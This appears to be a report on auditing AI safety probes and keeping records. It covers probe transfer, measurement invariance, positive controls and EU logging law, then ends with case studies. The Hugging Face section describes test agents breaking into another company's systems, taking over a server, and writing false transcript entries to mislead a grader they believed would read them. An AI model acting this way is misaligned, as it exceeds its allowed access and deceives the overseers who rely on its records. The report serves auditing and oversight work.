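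### Whether probes transfer between models

Probes transfer best between a model and its direct descendants. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model. One was a chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by training the base model on another model's reasoning. The prompts came from XSTest, which pairs harmless requests such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with dangerous ones that use the same words.

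The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35° in the successors, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from OR-Bench, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. A simple model of the rotation predicts that the probe keeps cos θ of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts, or 87% at 30°. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98%, which was more than predicted in all four cases. Part of the rotation may have been perpendicular to w, where the probe can't detect it. The angle between two models' directions is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe still works.

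The threshold transferred less well. OR-Bench includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. A provider that relied on the AUC would have missed this increase in false positives. The study is limited because Tsatsos trained the probes on only 450 prompts and all the base models came from the Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 families.

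Tsatsos also reviews earlier work by Kissane and colleagues, who applied an autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B to the chat version. It preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for an autoencoder trained on the chat model itself. The same approach worked poorly on a small Gemma model, so a shared base model does not guarantee that an autoencoder will transfer.

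Between model families, a probe needs a learned map. Sadeghi and Becker moved probes for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, fitting the maps on neutral text without labels. They measured the share of above-chance performance that survived:

share kept = (AUC of the transferred probe − 0.5) / (AUC of the target's own probe − 0.5)

The transferred probe kept between 81% and 91% of the target's own probe's AUC above chance (0.5). If the target's own probe had an AUC of 0.90, a transferred probe that kept 85% of the margin above chance would have an AUC of 0.84. That might be good enough to find conversations for people to review, but it is a large loss for an alarm that suspends accounts.

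Transferring a direction between models was less reliable for changing a model's behavior than for reading its state. Researchers can steer a model by adding a direction to its hidden states. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the transferred direction lost a larger share of its steering effect than the probe lost of its performance. However, nine of the 12 results were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports a similar contrast. Without retraining, transferred features usually supported probes better than random ones did, while transferred directions for changing the language of a reply worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others. A property can therefore be detected in the same way in two models that use it differently.

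### When a score means the same in two models

Psychologists face a similar problem when they give a questionnaire to two groups, such as speakers of different languages. Their standard for comparing the scores is measurement invariance. Applied to a probe, it requires that

P(s | T, model) = P(s | T)

where s is the score and T is the true level of the property. If an auditor knows how dangerous a prompt is, learning which model produced the score should give no further help in predicting that score.

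Psychologists usually test this in stages. In a simple version for one probe, the score in each model is s = a + b·T + noise, and each stage requires more of the equation to match across models.

| Stage | What has to match | What an auditor can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The score depends on the same property | Whether each model registers the property |
| Metric | Also the slope b | Differences between prompts |
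| Scalar | Also the starting point a | Average scores |
| Strict | Also the spread of the noise | Error rates at a fixed threshold |

Suppose experts rate the danger T of each prompt from 0 to 5. The old model's scores follow 0.50 + 0.10·T and the new model's follow 0.45 + 0.10·T. Each extra point of danger adds 0.10 to the score in both models, but a threshold of 0.900 corresponds to a danger of 4.0 in the old model and 4.5 in the new one. Ignoring noise, a prompt rated 4.2 would set off the alarm on the old model, where it scores 0.92, but not on the new one, where it scores 0.87. Lowering the new model's threshold to 0.850 would correct this.

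The ratings have to come from outside both models, for example from several people who don't see the scores. The auditor should also repeat the test on subgroups of prompts, such as those with a lot of security jargon, because a new model may respond more strongly to the jargon while the overall averages stay the same.

Tsatsos's results don't meet this standard. If T is the label "harmless" or "harmful", the share of harmless prompts scoring above the threshold should be the same in the base and reasoning models, but it wasn't. The probe still ranked prompts about equally well in both, so the provider could keep the weights w but would have to choose and test a new threshold.

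### A positive control for each model

An auditor also needs to know that the measurement method works on the model being audited. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, came close to publishing three false results because they had not checked this. They were testing whether language models wrongly let later tokens affect earlier ones. They ran each model on two sequences that differed only in the last token and compared the hidden states at every earlier position. In a correct model, the differences should be exactly zero.

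Three versions of a model called Falcon-H1 gave zero at every layer, normally a perfect result, because they had loaded incorrectly and were ignoring their input. Two different sequences gave identical outputs, so the test would have found no differences whether or not the design was sound. The team exposed the problem with a positive control, in which they planted 24 faults in each model to see whether the test would find them. The test found all 24 in each of eight other models, and none in any of the Falcon models.

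Kim and colleagues therefore accept a clean result only if the positive control has passed on the same loaded copy of the model. A control on one model can't replace a control on another, because the test's sensitivity also varies between models. The weakest planted fault that the test could trace to the right layer was 100 times weaker in Gemma 3 1B than in four of the other models. In LFM2-1.2B, the test couldn't trace any fault at a tenth of full strength or less, and the team doesn't know why.

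The test inputs also have to resemble real use. The first tests used sequences of 48 tokens. The team later found faults in two released models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, which process text in chunks of 256 and 128 tokens. Information leaked only across the boundaries between chunks, so both models would have passed a 48-token test.

Kim and colleagues studied a programming fault, but they make their argument about any audit that draws a conclusion from the absence of a signal. Suppose a provider moves its cyberattack probe to a new model and sees no alarms for a week. There may have been no attacks, or the probe may be reading the wrong layer or a direction that no longer carries the information. To find out, the provider should send the new model known attacks, from obvious to subtle and from short to very long, and record how many the probe catches. It should run this control on the same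 servers that handle customers' requests, and repeat it whenever the weights or the serving software change.

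## Legal record-keeping duties and records that failed investigators

Recomputing a score requires records that cost money to keep, and a provider may prefer not to keep them. The law could require it to, but existing record-keeping rules mostly cover events, such as when somebody used a system, what it received, what it returned and who approved a change. An auditor usually can't recompute a score such as 0.902 from a log of these events.

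### Six months of logs under the EU AI Act

Three provisions of the European Union's AI Act set detailed logging rules for systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI that employers use to pick applicants, AI that lenders use to judge credit, and safety components of regulated products such as medical devices.

| Provision | Who must act | Duty | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | The provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
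| Article 19 | The provider | Keep those logs, as far as it controls them | Six months |
| Article 26(6) | The deployer (the organization using the system) | Keep those logs, as far as it controls them | Six months |

Both retention periods can be longer if the system's purpose or another law calls for it, and data protection law can change them too.

Article 12 requires logs of events that help people notice risks or substantial changes to a system and monitor it in use. It doesn't specify which events to log, except for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a database. Those systems must log at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An auditor could use that record to repeat the search, but would also need the weights, the software version and the threshold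 to recompute the similarity score behind the match. Article 12 doesn't list any of these.

None of the three provisions mentions hidden states, logits or token IDs. A separate duty to keep technical documentation for ten years covers software versions and the intended hardware. But that documentation describes the product, while an auditor needs to know which machine handled a given request and with which settings.

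The duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Even then, these articles may not help the suspended user. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk merely because a probe monitors its prompts, so the provider might have no duty under them. Even if it did, it could have lawfully deleted the log by the time the user complained seven months later.

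### Two unfinished standards

Article 12 is short, and companies will look to technical standards for the details. Once the EU has formally recognized a standard, a company that follows it can presume it meets the matching legal requirement. Two draft standards cover logging. The international one is ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). The European one is prEN 18229-1, the first part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

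Neither standard was final in June 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). The international standard had just reached its final draft, and the European one was out for comment. A catalogue entry for the European version of the international standard, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives a publication date of June 14, 2027. If that date holds, companies will have the published text for less than six months before the first duties start.

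Both drafts treat logging as part of risk management. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the European draft has companies use their risk management to identify which events to log. The draft also distinguishes changes in "internal factors" from changes in external ones. VDE's examples of internal factors are sensor values, performance and data, so the term is much broader than hidden states. The published scope of 24970 is likewise the logging of events. A company could choose to log a probe score as an event, and a sensible risk assessment might lead it to do so when the score can trigger an account suspension. The auditor still could not recompute the score from that record.

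### Asking for one case

A rule about logs is easier to enforce if somebody regularly tries to use them. The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, an essay by the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas, proposes that regulators pick one recent decision that AI influenced and ask the organization to reconstruct it within a set time, perhaps 72 hours. The file would need four things:

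- the input, output, resulting action and any human edits, with times
- the system in force, including the model or build identifier, its instructions, key settings and approvals
- the sources that shaped the outcome
- the person responsible, the checks made and the reasons for later changes

The provider of the cyberattack probe could pass this drill by producing the prompt, the score of 0.902, the model's version number, the hidden instructions and the name of whoever approved the threshold. The auditor would then know a lot about the suspension but could still lack the token IDs, a hash of the weights and the type of GPU, which are all part of the minimum log for recomputation.

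Many organizations would probably fail even the easier test. Ojewale and colleagues write that after an error, organizations often can't reconstruct which version was live, because the evidence is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. An organization that ran a drill would discover this problem before it received a complaint.

Australia's rules for its own government agencies have a similar gap. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 4* requires agencies to make AI systems auditable from end to end. Its suggested measures include recording the system version, any modifications, who made them and on what authority. But agencies may switch the capture of inputs and outputs on or off. The standard also mentions reproducibility, meaning similar performance from the same dataset. Two models could meet that test and still give quite different scores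 to the same prompt.

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. A developer could meet these deadlines without storing any of the model's hidden states. The deadlines also start only when somebody notices the incident, which depends on the company's own monitoring.

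### How OpenAI connected two incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the breach, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The public therefore knows about the records mainly from two reports published on August 26, OpenAI's own technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research.

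OpenAI had warning signs well before it understood them. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders traced it to the benchmark and saw that agents were leaving one another messages on an internal server for software packages, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, a second investigation found that agents had taken control of that server. According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders still didn't see the significance of the messages. Better logging alone wouldn't have prevented this mistake, since the logs had already set off an alert.

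The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face announced a breach on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19, another alert led OpenAI's responders to an outside account where the agents had stored files, including Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI passed the credentials on, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's server.

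Ordinary event records kept by two separate companies were enough to show whose agents had done it, without any logits or hidden states. The match between the two sets of records is fairly strong evidence because Hugging Face had collected its half before it knew that OpenAI was involved.

### How METR measured what was missing

METR had two main sources. The first was a copy of the storage area the agents had used as a message board, with about 1.2 million entries that made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The second was a set of transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning.

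OpenAI initially supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test this selection, METR drew 100 random messages from the message board. Fifteen concerned Hugging Face, and METR could find who wrote only three of them in the transcripts. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

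This led OpenAI to provide 1,196 transcripts found by a simple search for contact with the message board. METR already had some of them. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR found the exact action behind 93 and believed that six more came from agents whose transcripts were in the set. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity and showed a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

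An auditor of internal values could borrow this method. A provider can hand over transcripts that are individually perfect but leave out most of what happened, and rereading them won't reveal the omission. As in *Hearsay*, a second record exposed the omission, though in this case that record was far from ideal because the agents had written it themselves.

Much of the remaining gap came from resets of the containers, the isolated environments in which the agents worked. A reset deleted the latest part of an agent's transcript and returned its memory to an earlier point, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent reasoned about finding messages that it had written but didn't remember sending. METR estimates that resets erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board.

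A reset should interfere less with recomputing hidden states than an ordinary gap in a log does, because the agent continued from the earlier memory and its later hidden states didn't depend on the deleted text. But the hidden states from the deleted text can't be recomputed, because nobody has the tokens. METR also found transcripts that appeared to stop too early. In three cases, a message appeared between half an hour and three and a half hours after its author's transcript ended.

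The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, for example by asking the computer for the date, and spaced the other actions evenly between them. METR tested this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them from the rest. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the errors were under five minutes, but the largest was about nine hours. The test drew disproportionately on stretches with many known times, so METR warns that some estimates elsewhere may also be hours off. Event logs with reliable timestamps would have made this estimation unnecessary.

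### False entries in the transcripts

The agents wrongly believed that an automatic grader would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks, so some tried to make their transcripts show something other than what the computer had done. METR found at least 96 transcripts, over 7% of the set, in which an agent had succeeded in doing this. In one test, the agent appeared to tell the computer to print "REAL" and then wait, but the transcript shows the word "SPOOFTEST" and no wait.

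All the cases METR found were small experiments that a reader could easily spot, but its first search for deception had missed them. METR expects the true number of cases to be somewhat higher.

Such an entry spoils an audit of what the computer did, which requires the true output. But an auditor who wants to recompute the model's hidden states needs the false output, because that is what the model read. A complete log would keep both, with the true output recorded somewhere the agent can't reach.

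OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs that its graders or monitors receive, but METR found false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. These statements could both be true if graders and monitors receive a different log, but neither report says that they do. METR supports its claim with a count and worked examples, so an auditor should treat the transcripts as altered in places and ask OpenAI which log its monitors receive.

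METR saw no agent successfully change a transcript after the fact, but says it can't rule this out. Agents did edit some logs they could reach, but a different mechanism produced the transcripts. By July 19, agents had administrator access to the system that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board on July 20. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had altered the copy in any important way, partly because they had little reason to. A hash of the board, sent to an outsider each day, would have shown whether anything written before the agents gained that access was later changed.

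The record before July 7 is less complete. OpenAI says that on July 5 it took the compromised server offline and preserved its storage. According to METR, OpenAI also said that the switch to a new server on July 6 erased the messages on the earlier board. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI kept a copy of the old storage that METR didn't receive. METR saw only one transcript from before the switch, and OpenAI assured METR that it was missing no critical steps from the days in between.

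### Questions that transcripts couldn't answer

METR could read what the research model had written but couldn't run the model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and said that its own researchers had no access either. This was a reasonable precaution after the model had just attacked another company, but it also stopped METR from testing whether the model would still have joined the attack with a different prompt. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about how the behavior arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

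OpenAI put the weights in restricted storage, so someone with a sufficient log could in principle still recompute the model's hidden states. But neither of METR's main sources was a log of internal values to compare them with.

OpenAI searched the saved written reasoning from earlier training runs and found that cheating and the probing of off-limits systems had become more common as training went on. This is useful evidence about when the behavior developed, but it can't show what changed inside the model, and the search would miss anything the model didn't write down.

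Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR relied on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, at a cost of about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. These agents overlooked a large amount of data in one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis but isn't confident that it would have noticed. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* argued that this method would fail completely if the models were cooperating against their investigators. That seems right, and it is a reason to check at least some of the findings with simple programs or another company's model.

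### A car that sent its record away

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows that a complete record can also fail investigators. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on drove past the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida. It hit a parked car and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver had been reaching for a phone he had dropped.

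Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" containing camera video and vehicle data, then deleted its own copy. The victims' lawyers asked Tesla for this data, and the company said it didn't have it. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the lawyers then hired a hacker, who recovered the data from a chip in the car. Tesla later told the court that the data had been on its servers all along. It admitted handling the matter clumsily but denied hiding anything.

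On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict.

The snapshot was an event record. The lawyers could use it without recomputing the hidden states of Autopilot's neural networks, because they mainly needed to show what the car had recorded and how it had behaved. But the company they were suing had the only intact copy they knew of. The trial also took place more than six years after the crash, so a six-month retention period would not have helped them.

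The table compares these cases with the faults that Anthropic described in its 2025 postmortem.

| Case | What the records held | What was missing or out of reach | Effect on the three kinds of check | Were event logs enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: whose agents did it | Alerts, stored files and credentials at two companies | An earlier link between the alerts | None needed | Yes |
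| Hugging Face: what the agents did | Messages and about 1,300 transcripts | Just under 10% of board activity, exact times, some true outputs | Recomputation blocked for the deleted stretches | Mostly |
| Hugging Face: why the model did it | Written reasoning | Access to the model, logged internal values | Reproduction and recomputation blocked for METR; comparison limited to text | No |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Camera video and vehicle data | The lawyers' access to Tesla's copy | None needed for the verdict | Yes, once recovered |
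| Anthropic's three faults | Benchmark results and user reports | Engineers' access to many of the affected conversations | Reproduction and comparison between platforms delayed | No |
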